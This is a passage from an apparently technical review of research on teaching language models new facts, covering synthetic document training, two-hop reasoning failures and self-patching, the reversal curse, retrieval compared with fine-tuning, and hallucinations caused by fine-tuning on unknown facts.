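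There is some direct evidence that synthetic documents also work for true facts. Wang and colleagues compared training on real articles about events after the models' cutoff with training on the same number of tokens of synthetic documents. The synthetic documents taught the events about as well, and sometimes better. True updates should also be easier to teach than most of the false claims, because they are usually plausible.

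However, most of the experiments implanted one claim at a time. One model was given twenty false and twenty true claims, still far fewer than a year of updates would involve. Wang and colleagues found that further training on math problems did not weaken the implanted claims, but those problems contained no competing facts. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, later training on other facts made earlier ones unusable.

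Another obstacle is that the model can learn the documents' invented details as fact. The Fibonacci model repeated Marconi's name and a fictional hedge fund's results as established knowledge. In an experiment on false claims, details such as a quote from a nonexistent researcher do no harm and may even help the claim spread. But a developer who used SDF to teach a true guideline would have to check that thousands of generated documents did not also teach false studies, dates and names. The developer could check them against a short list of approved facts, but this would add to the cost and might reduce the variety that makes the method work.

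## Why a memorized fact may not be usable

When a fine-tuned model fails a derived question, its answer doesn't show whether the model lacks the fact or has it in a form it can't use. Dai and colleagues examined the internal workings of fine-tuned models to find out. They argue that the model often has the fact, but not in the layers where it combines facts.

### Facts that models learned but could not combine

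The facts came from two public databases, one biomedical and one about academic papers. Dai and colleagues tested six open-weight models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the models correctly answered only 4% to 6% of a sample of the training questions, so nearly all the facts were new to them.

Chaining questions leave out a middle link. For example, the answer to "Which drug targets the genes or proteins that are expressed in embryo?" is mecasermin, and the missing link is the protein IGFBP3. Intersection questions ask what two things share, such as the protein that carries both acitretin and propiolactone. For intersection questions, the models also learned distracting facts, such as a side effect of acitretin.

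Dai and colleagues measured the accuracy gap at the end of training and the delay between a model memorizing the facts and being able to use them. To measure the gap, they trained each model with LoRA on 1,000 facts for 50 epochs. Accuracy was 97% to 100% on the trained questions, 77% to 98% on intersection questions and only 5% to 18% on chaining questions. Larger models did little better. When they varied the number of facts for one Qwen model from 100 to 10,000, chaining accuracy stayed between 8% and 18%.

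To measure the delay, they trained a separate copy of the model for each test question, using only the facts behind that question. With LoRA, the copies memorized the two facts behind a chaining question after about 10 epochs. The copies that learned to answer the question reliably did so after about 16 epochs, but only about a third of all the copies answered it correctly at the end of training. Full fine-tuning was faster, taking 2 to 3 epochs to memorize the facts and 4 to 8 to use them.

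The delay is hard to interpret because these copies had so little to learn. A copy trained on the embryo example learned two new answers, IGFBP3 and mecasermin, and the correct answer to the test question was mecasermin. If it had learned to answer "mecasermin" to any question beginning "Which drug targets", it would have been right without combining facts. The runs with 1,000 facts mostly rule out this shortcut, so their low chaining scores are better evidence.

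### Self-patching

A language model processes a question through a stack of layers, between 16 and 36 in these models. After each layer, every token has a state, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as its input. Self-patching moves a state from one layer to another:

1. The researchers give the fine-tuned model the chaining question and record the state of the word "embryo" after one layer, such as layer 27.
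2. They run the same question again and, at a different layer, such as layer 18, replace the state of "embryo" with the recorded one.
3. The model finishes its computation from there and writes an answer.
4. The researchers repeat this for every pair of layers. They count the question as recovered if any pair produces "mecasermin".

The recorded state comes from the same model and the same question, so patching adds no outside information. These are the results for the biomedical facts:

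| Model | Trained | Chaining | Chaining, patched | Intersection | Intersection, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 8% | 44% | 79% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 11% | 54% | 80% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 12% | 50% | 77% | 96% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99% | 10% | 32% | 87% | 98% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99% | 13% | 40% | 82% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 18% | 46% | 80% | 92% |

On the academic facts, patching raised chaining accuracy from 5–8% to 18–31%. Across both databases, accuracy rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2.

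The most effective patches copied a state from an early or late layer into a middle one. Dai and colleagues conclude that the middle layers combine facts, while fine-tuning first stores new facts in early or late layers. The model can use a fact stored there to answer the trained question, but not a question that requires a second step.

When the scan was repeated during training, patching rarely helped until the model had memorized the facts. After that, it worked for some pairs of layers, and the number of such pairs grew with further training. In successful runs, the model eventually needed no patch, but in failed runs the number stopped growing before that point, which Dai and colleagues attribute to the loss vanishing after memorization. The scans come from the copies trained on one question's facts, so some of the successes may reflect the "mecasermin" shortcut.

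### How much of the gain is luck

The patched scores are upper bounds because the researchers chose the best pair of layers for each question after seeing which ones worked. A model with 36 layers has 1,296 pairs. If each pair had an independent 0.05% chance of producing the right answer, at least one would succeed on 48% of questions. The effect of luck must be much smaller than this, since neighboring layers often give the same result, but some of the gain could come from having so many attempts.

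As a control, Dai and colleagues inserted the state of an entity from an unrelated question. This raised Qwen2.5-3B's chaining accuracy from 11% to 18%, while self-patching raised it to 54%. However, the control moved a state only between matching layers, which allowed 36 attempts, compared with 1,296 for self-patching. A control with the same number of attempts might have scored higher.

In a more convincing test on about 500 failed chaining questions, patching at the entity's name recovered 64% of them, while patching at a random other position in the question recovered 14%. If the researchers tried the same pairs of layers at both positions, luck alone can't explain the difference.

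A simpler intervention, prompting for two steps of reasoning before the answer, also helped. It raised chaining accuracy from 8% to 13% for the smallest Qwen model and from 12% to 39% for the largest. The largest model could therefore often retrieve both facts if it wrote out the first one. This supports the suspicion that FineTuneBench's one-word answers hid some of what the models it tested could do. The reasoning prompt lowered intersection accuracy, though some of that drop may come from the marking, which rejected any response without the label "Answer:".

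### Moving the fact during training

Dai and colleagues turned their explanation into a training method, layer-wise representation self-distillation. It adds a term to the loss that pulls the state of the entity's name in a middle layer toward its state in a later one:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · |middle state − late state|² / |late state|²

The middle layer is halfway through the model and the late layer three-quarters of the way through. The late state serves as a fixed target, and λ sets the strength of the pull. The method needs no chaining questions in training and no patching afterward. With λ = 1, average chaining accuracy over the later epochs was:

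| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the added term |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.2% | 15.7% |

Accuracy on the trained questions stayed at about 98%. Chaining accuracy improved in all twelve comparisons between runs with the same random seed, so the gains are probably real. But the models still failed more than four-fifths of the chaining questions, and the Llama models gained only 2 to 3 points.

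The method's success only partly supports the explanation behind it. Applying the same loss to the words just before the entity's name did not help, which suggests that the name matters. But in pilot runs on Qwen2.5-3B, pulling layer 18 toward layer 11 worked about as well as pulling layer 11 toward layer 18. Both raised accuracy from about 10% to 15–16%. This doesn't contradict the explanation, since early states also worked in self-patching, but it suggests that the benefit doesn't come specifically from bringing late knowledge forward.

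### Other tests of the layer explanation

Models also have trouble combining facts from their original training. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied questions such as who is the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". It used cases in which the model could answer that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his spouse, but could not answer the combined question. Moving an internal state from a later layer to an earlier one corrected the answer in 32% to 66% of these cases, again with the best pair of layers chosen afterward.

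Biran and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes identifies Lennon too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the fact about his spouse. Dai and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the failures, because states from early layers also worked in their patches. Either way, pretrained facts can fail in the same way, so low chaining scores alone do not show that fine-tuning stores facts badly.

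In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans directly tested whether putting facts in the right layers helps. They fine-tuned models on facts about fictional people, for example that Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models then had to say where Russ's spouse was born. Each question and answer appeared in 30 wordings, and the training data included worked examples about other couples.

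All four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, learned the separate facts but did no better than chance when they had to immediately answer a question that combined two of them. They did well when they could write out the intermediate step. Even then, GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o mini, which Balesni and colleagues connect to GPT-4o's weaker results in FineTuneBench. Varied wording helps a lot with rephrased questions, but it was not enough for a model to combine two new facts without writing out the intermediate step.

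Balesni and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B to store the marriages in roughly its first 12 layers and the birthplaces in the next 12, but accuracy remained near chance. If the order of storage had been the only problem, the model should have answered about half of the questions correctly even without this intervention, since the facts would be in the right order half the time by luck. The experiment therefore makes a simple account based on location less likely. It doesn't refute Dai and colleagues, who argue that the model fails to bring facts into the layers that combine them, not that it stores them in the wrong order.

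The same model did better when only one of the facts was new. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favorite programming language was Scala, it had to give an attribute of Scala that it already knew. It knew only about 65% of the attributes, and it answered about 20% of such questions correctly without writing out any steps. This is closer to what most developers need, because users will usually combine an updated fact with older knowledge. The chaining questions in the study by Dai and colleagues were unusually hard because they required two new facts.

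Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model has difficulty because the middle link has two roles. When the model learns who Russ's spouse is, it learns to produce "Hay" as an answer, but to find Hay's birthplace, it must use "Hay" to start a new lookup. The internal state that leads the model to output a name may not work as the input to another lookup. Writing the name down solves this, because the model then processes it like any other word in the text. This is still a hypothesis, and it doesn't fully explain why a pretrained fact can supply the second step when a fine-tuned one can't.

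### From combined questions to rephrased ones

None of these experiments tests why models fail rephrased questions. A rephrased question needs only one fact and usually contains the same name, so the model has nothing to combine. The layer explanation could still apply if new wording shifts the lookup to different layers, but that is an inference. The model may instead have tied the answer to the words that came before it in training, a simpler explanation that the probes in Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments support. Researchers could test the layer explanation by applying self-patching to questions that a model answers correctly in the trained wording but not in a new one.

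Correct answers can also differ in how easily they are disturbed. In *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026) pushed the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B in a chosen direction until its answer changed, both before and after fine-tuning it on facts from Wikipedia. For questions that the model newly got right, the push needed to change the answer rose from 4% to 7% of the size of the state. For answers that had been right all along, it reached 11%. The newly learned answers were easier to change than those, but the measure does not show whether the model would still answer correctly if the questions were reworded.

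### The reversal curse

The reversal curse is a clear example of a memorized fact that a model cannot use. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and then asked them who directed it.

The researchers used 30 invented celebrities whose names always came before their descriptions, and another 30 whose descriptions always came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept the same order. The models also trained on facts about other celebrities in both orders, which might have taught them that such statements can be reversed. The table gives the results for the largest GPT-3 model on new prompts.

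| Order in training | Same order in the test | Reversed order in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because the answer had to match exactly, which is harder for a long description than for a name. The model failed more completely on the reversed questions than the scores alone suggest, because when given the description, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. Changing the model size, the training settings or the amount of data made no difference.

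Each fact had 30 wordings, so varying the wording does not prevent the problem if every version has the same order. The problem arises because the training loss for "A is B" rewards a model for predicting B after A but does not directly reward it for predicting A after B, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update adds information about the film to the model's representation of Barrington, but does not add information about Barrington to its representation of the film. A model can easily infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in its prompt.

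Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in knowledge from pretraining. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79% of the time. Given the parent's name, it could name the child only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data, and GPT-4 may have avoided some questions about private individuals.

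### When models can reverse a fact

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, that the result depends on how the question is asked. They trained six chat models on the same kind of data and tested them with both open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. When the training sentences put the name before the description, the models gave the right name for a description at most 4% of the time in open questions, but picked it from the options 65% to 78% of the time.

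The models may have done this without reversing the fact. Each option contained a name, so a model could recall the description that went with it and check whether it matched. Lin and colleagues found that when models were asked to write down a relevant fact before answering, they usually began with a name. This also explains why models trained on text that put the description first gave the right name in 85% to 94% of open questions, but did little better than chance when choosing it from four options. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a trained fact look more or less usable than an open question does.

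How well a model answers reversed questions also depends on its training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on such questions for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, and 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained ordinary models on each text both forward and backward, keeping names intact in the backward version. This greatly improved the models' performance on reversed questions.

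Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, tried to solve the problem without training on reversed facts. They proved that a simplified one-layer model trained only on who each person's husband is gives every candidate the same score when asked for a wife. Adding statements that link each person to themselves breaks the tie. When they added sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" to the training data of a real model with 1 billion parameters, accuracy on reversed questions rose from about zero to about 50%.

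The method is fragile. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers but only 10% when they were three tokens long. The plainer sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work. The version that worked nearly states the reversed fact, because the model has separately learned that Alice's husband is Bob.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined what changes inside a model when such remedies work. They trained Gemma-3 4B to restore a full sentence from a copy with some words hidden. Accuracy on reversed questions about fictional celebrities rose from near zero to 45%. It fell back to zero when the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question asked for, because the model had to practice predicting that name from the rest of the sentence.

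Even after successful training, the model's internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart. A simple classifier could not tell from the change in internal state between two facts whether the second was the reverse of the first or unrelated to it. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model had probably stored the two directions separately, although their test could have missed a more complicated link. A developer who needs both directions should train the model on both.

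## Fine-tuning compared with putting the fact in the prompt, and its effect on other answers

A fine-tuned model can easily answer many of the questions it gets wrong if the fact is put in its prompt. A developer adding new facts therefore has to consider whether fine-tuning is worth doing, and how it might affect answers that were already right.

### Retrieval against continued pretraining

Ovadia and colleagues did an early direct comparison of the two methods in 2023. They collected Wikipedia passages about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the training data of their three models ended. GPT-4 wrote four multiple-choice questions about each passage and picked the two most specific. After a manual check, the researchers had 910 questions with four options each.

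They trained each model on the passages for at most five epochs, using either the original text alone or the original text plus ten paraphrases of each passage. For retrieval, they added up to five of the best-matching passages to the prompt.

| Accuracy on current events | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Orca-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 48.1% | 35.3% | 45.6% |
| Trained on the passages | 50.4% | 21.9% | 51.1% |
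| Trained with ten paraphrases | 58.8% | 39.2% | 56.6% |
| Retrieval | 87.5% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| Trained with paraphrases, plus retrieval | 83.0% | 52.0% | 82.6% |

Training on the original passages barely improved accuracy for two of the models and lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases in all three models. Even with ten paraphrases, training improved accuracy at most about a quarter as much as retrieval did.

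The test suited retrieval, because every question came from a single passage in the store. Ten paraphrases is also very few by later standards. Tang and colleagues came close to the accuracy of putting the right passage in the prompt, using 4,000 times as much text as their source contained. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) reports beating retrieval on a reading comprehension test after training on up to 700 million tokens of synthetic text. Producing more text with existing methods had stopped helping before that point, so the method mattered as well as the quantity. The large gap in 2023 therefore reflects a modest amount of training and is not a fixed limit.

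### Multi-hop questions about the events of 2024

A more recent comparison seems to reverse the result. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, wrote over 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events of 2024 and tested three models with about 7 billion parameters. This time SFT came out ahead:

| Accuracy on 2024 events | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-Instruct |
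|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 27.6% | 27.8% | 32.6% |
| Continued pretraining | 32.0% | 32.9% | 39.2% |
| Retrieval | 65.4% | 67.2% | 75.3% |
| SFT | 81.3% | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The training questions make SFT's lead hard to interpret. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote two questions about every 200-token passage, and the researchers trained on DeepSeek-R1's questions and tested on GPT-4's. Questions about the same short passage will often cover the same facts, so the training data probably included many of the test answers.

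SFT also taught the model the test format. It added a classification head, an extra output layer that scores the four options, while the models using retrieval had to assign a high probability to the right letter. The same kind of training raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from about 35% to about 80% on QASC, a set of science questions with eight options. Knowledge of recent events can't explain that gain, and some of the gain on the 2024 questions probably also came from learning the format. Yang and colleagues did not test retrieval with a model that had already learned the format from questions about other events, which would have been a fairer comparison.

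The questions may also be easier than "multi-hop" suggests. The question writers saw one passage at a time, so a search that finds the passage probably finds every fact needed to answer the question. In WikiBigEdit, by contrast, the search found both necessary facts only about 10% of the time.

Continued pretraining gained only 4 to 7 points here, even though it ran for 20 epochs rather than five or fewer. In both studies, training on raw documents alone taught models little.

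### The same text in the prompt and in the weights

Search quality complicates these comparisons. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* by either fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset or pasting all or a large part of the dataset into the prompt. They scored answers by comparing the probabilities of several possible completions, without showing the model the options.

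One test reused the fictional celebrities from *The Reversal Curse*. The model answered the reversed questions almost perfectly when the descriptions were in its prompt, but after fine-tuning it scored near zero, which is worse than guessing. The wrong options included names the model had learned to give as answers in training, and it preferred those names regardless of the question. Lin and colleagues had found much higher scores on similar data, but they showed the model the options.

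The richest dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects, using a real-world structure but invented words for everything in it. Dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". The model should infer that gruds are rony from articles stating that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony. Overall, it did better with the articles in its prompt than after training on them. The advantage was small for rephrased statements and larger for reversals and inferences like the one about gruds. Neither method did well when the articles gave only a category's parent category.

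Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversed facts in this dataset. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts gave the model another way to infer the answer. For example, a model that has learned that eagles have wings has some reason to link eagles to birds, even if the training text states their relation only as "birds include eagles."

Their remedy is to have a model reason with the facts in a prompt, then add what it writes to the training data. The model rewords and reverses each sentence separately. It also reads the whole dataset alongside one document and writes out what follows from them together. The added text improved fine-tuning across the tests, and in many cases the fine-tuned model did better than the original model with the dataset in its prompt. Splitting the documents into single sentences increased the benefit, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a model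 can tie a fact to the sentences before it.

The generated training text may contain the reversed fact itself, so the model can answer a reversed question by recalling it and has not necessarily become better at inference. This is still useful to a developer if the text covers the inferences that users will need.

The study used one model and mostly nonsense words, which may have made both methods look worse than they would with ordinary facts. For the largest datasets, the researchers included only one document in eight in the prompt, partly because the extra text in longer prompts interfered with the model's answers.

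### What can go wrong with retrieval

Retrieval fails when the search misses the relevant document, and adding more documents does not reliably fix this. Ovadia and colleagues tried between one and five passages on exam questions in subjects such as anatomy and chemistry and found no number that worked best. Mistral-7B answered 54% of the college chemistry questions correctly with one passage and 47% with five, though some of that difference is noise because there were only about 100 questions. Retrieval beat fine-tuning in 28 of the study's 30 comparisons on these subjects, but the comparisons used retrieval's best score across the five passage counts. A developer who has to choose the number of passages in advance would not have that advantage.

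Retrieval also makes every prompt longer. Yang and colleagues added four passages of up to 1,000 tokens each, so a one-line question could become a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. Fine-tuning takes more computation at the start but less per question. Tang and colleagues used 120 million tokens of training text, which is as much text as adding four of their 150-token passages to each of 200,000 prompts. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading it, so fine-tuning would break even after about 600,000 questions, not counting the work of writing the training text. That might be justified for a popular set of facts that rarely changes, but not for a price list that changes every month.

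A model may ignore the right text even when it is in the prompt. According to *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), earlier research found that models often keep a memorized answer when the prompt contradicts it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that models tend to rely on memory for well-known facts and on the supplied text when they are less sure, and that a small change in the order of the documents can reverse the result. The problem is therefore more likely with replaced facts than with new ones, for which the model has no memorized answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites evidence that models respond strongly to counterevidence when the prompt presents it coherently, and Qwen3 answered most questions correctly when its prompt contained O'Neill and colleagues' counterintuitive facts.

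The opposite error is to believe a document that is wrong or out of date. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) describes how a standard retrieval system can follow such a document even when the model's own answer differs. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) argues that no fixed rule for trusting one side can be right, because the decision depends on how reliable the documents are in a particular system:

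odds that the text is right = usual odds for this collection × evidence from this question

If the retrieved text is right in nine out of ten conflicts with the model's memory, the odds in its favor are 9 to 1. Evidence that favors the model's memory by 3 to 1 reduces those odds to 3 to 1, so the system should still follow the text. If the text is right only half the time, the same evidence reduces the odds to 1 to 3, and the system should follow the model's memory. A developer who uses retrieval for updates must therefore remove old documents as well as add new ones.

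### Known and unknown facts in the training data

Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so its answers to questions without retrieved text stay the same, whereas fine-tuning can change those answers. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether learning new facts makes a model give wrong answers to questions it used to get right.

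They first had to find out what the model, Google's PaLM 2-S, already knew. For each question, they wrote ten prompts with different worked examples. They recorded the model's top answer to each prompt and 16 answers sampled with some randomness, 170 in all. The questions came from Wikidata and fell into four groups:

| Group | Correct answers before fine-tuning | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
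| Highly known | Top answer always correct | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Top answer sometimes correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only some sampled answers correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | None | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues then trained copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts, keeping the number of examples constant. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on separate questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. By 50 epochs it had learned all the examples, and its accuracy on the separate questions had fallen.

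The next table gives accuracy on facts that were not in the training data, at the peak and after 50 epochs:

| Training data | Highly known test questions | All test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.7% → 98.4% | 40.5% → 40.0% |
| Maybe known | 98.4% → 97.5% | 43.6% → 43.2% |
| Weakly known | 95.0% → 73.5% | 39.2% → 35.4% |
| Unknown | 95.6% → 55.8% | 37.5% → 25.8% |
| Natural mixture | 98.0% → 95.5% | 43.5% → 41.8% |

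After training only on facts it didn't already know, the model wrongly answered more than two-fifths of the questions it had previously answered correctly every time. Its accuracy also fell on other kinds of question. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are located could make it worse at naming the founders of companies.

A regression across all the runs put the effect at

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known share learned) − 8.3 × (unknown share learned)

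Both shares are fractions of the whole training set. If half of the set is unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by about 4 points. In the run with such a set, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

Gekhman and colleagues recommend stopping training early or removing examples with facts the model doesn't already know. Both suit a developer who wants to teach a format and has included new facts by accident, but they don't help one who wants to teach the facts, because early stopping ends training when the model has barely learned them.

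The natural mixture looks more promising, since training on it lowered accuracy on the highly known questions by only 2.5 points. But it also contained far fewer unknown facts than the all-unknown set, so this result doesn't show how much the known examples helped. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) supports mixing more directly, since it found that adding a few known facts late in training reduced the errors.

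The same problem can arise in ordinary training data for chatbots. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (*Stick to What You Know*, 2026) took a set of 3,468 example conversations and removed the claims that Qwen3-4B could not consistently recall. When they asked the trained model for 500 short biographies, the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported rose from 36% to 56%. Much of this improvement came from saying less, as the model declined 252 of the requests, compared with 4 before, and made only half as many correct claims in total.

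### Why learning one name can damage another

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that training a model on facts it doesn't already know teaches it a general habit of guessing. In a follow-up study, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) propose that new facts interfere with old ones about subjects that the model represents similarly.

They first reproduced the damage in open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. After training on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, the smallest model lost about 15 points on other facts it had known well. Training on the known facts alone caused no such loss.

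They then taught the model invented places and the countries they belong to. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes as names. After the model learned 10,000 new places, its accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points with realistic names and 2.1 points with codes. With a million new places, it fell by 39 points with realistic names and at most 4 with codes. For example, a model that had learned that Bergadena is in Greece might say that Milan is in Greece too.

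In their simplified mathematical model, the effect on an old fact is a product:

change in the score of an answer ≈ push toward the new answer × overlap between the two subjects

Bergadena and Milan overlap a lot, so most of the push toward "Greece" carries over to Milan. A code overlaps very little with Milan. If a general habit of guessing were the main cause, training on codes should have done similar damage, since the model learned just as many unknown facts. But a model could also learn to guess only when a subject looks like a code, so the experiment does not completely rule out the older explanation.

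Kaplan and colleagues cut the drop in accuracy on old facts from 15 points to about 2 by adding a second term to the loss. The term penalizes the model when its next-word probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy, which has learned the question format but not the new facts. The model still learned nearly as many new facts. Limiting how far the weights could move was much less effective. They tested new facts only on the trained questions, so the method's effect on accuracy on rephrased questions is unknown.

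### Training on the model's own words

*MIXSD* (2026) takes a similar idea and applies it to the training answers. Its premise is that ordinary SFT does damage by forcing a model to copy text that it would be very unlikely to write. In the method, called MixSD, the original model writes the answers itself:

1. One copy of the model sees the question with the fact in its prompt, and another sees only the question.
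2. At each token, the program takes the next word from the copy without the fact with probability λ, and otherwise from the copy with it. Both copies then continue from the same text.
3. The program checks that the finished answer is correct. If not, it tries again up to ten times and then discards the example.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on the answers in the usual way.

For the ferry, the training answer might change from "45 minutes" to a sentence in the model's own style that includes "45 minutes". On one set of invented facts, with λ = 0.3, the results were:

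| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained questions: SFT | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained questions: MixSD | 100% | 94% | 99% |
| General ability: before training | 56.5% | 82.6% | 72.2% |
| General ability: SFT | 14.3% | 43.2% | 46.1% |
| General ability: MixSD | 39.9% | 74.3% | 70.0% |

General ability is the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. With λ raised to 0.5, the models kept slightly more general ability but learned slightly fewer facts. MixSD also worked for replaced facts. The models learned 97% to 99% of the changes, and the two larger models kept over 90% of their general ability.

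MixSD did less well on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 difficult real questions. After one epoch, the two larger models could answer 17% to 19% of them when trained with SFT, but only 9% to 11% when trained with MixSD. MixSD, the gentler method, may need more training to teach the same facts. As in the study by Kaplan and colleagues, the learning scores measure answers to the questions used in training, so they don't show whether the models could answer rephrased versions.

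Some of the damage from SFT looks more like copying from the training answers than lost knowledge. Qwen3-4B's score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 94% to 33%, but its coding score fell only from 86% to 85%. The training answers were short and showed no working, and the models often answered unrelated problems the same way. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained on a larger set of invented facts, about half of its wrong answers on a general knowledge test contained fictional names from that set. O'Neill and colleagues similarly found answers about older facts that contained material from newer ones.

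SFT can even make retrieval less effective. After training on that larger set, the models answered questions with both relevant and distracting facts in the prompt. With SFT, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell from 97% to zero, and Qwen3-8B's from nearly 100% to 71%. With MixSD, Qwen3-8B still scored 84%, but Qwen3-1.7B scored only 14%. This could explain why Ovadia and colleagues got worse results from combining fine-tuning with retrieval than from retrieval alone. A developer who plans to combine them should test the fine-tuned model with documents in its prompt.

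### Whether larger models suffer the same damage

Nearly all the measured harm comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters. The exception is PaLM 2-S, a Google model of undisclosed size and the only model Gekhman and colleagues tested. In *MIXSD*, which tested no model above 8 billion parameters, the larger models forgot less. After SFT on the larger set of invented facts, the models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters kept 1%, 47% and 61% of their original general scores.

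Results from larger models are mixed, and the training methods differ. LocFT-BF barely reduced the general ability of a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters, but that method changes only a small part of the network. Training on synthetic documents made gpt-oss-120b end some responses in gibberish. For the commercial models in FineTuneBench, the closest evidence is the date-change errors, but there are no scores from before training to compare them with. Wu and colleagues did not check whether GPT-4o could still answer unrelated questions it had answered correctly before, so their results don't show whether it suffered the loss that Gekhman and colleagues measured in PaLM 2-S.
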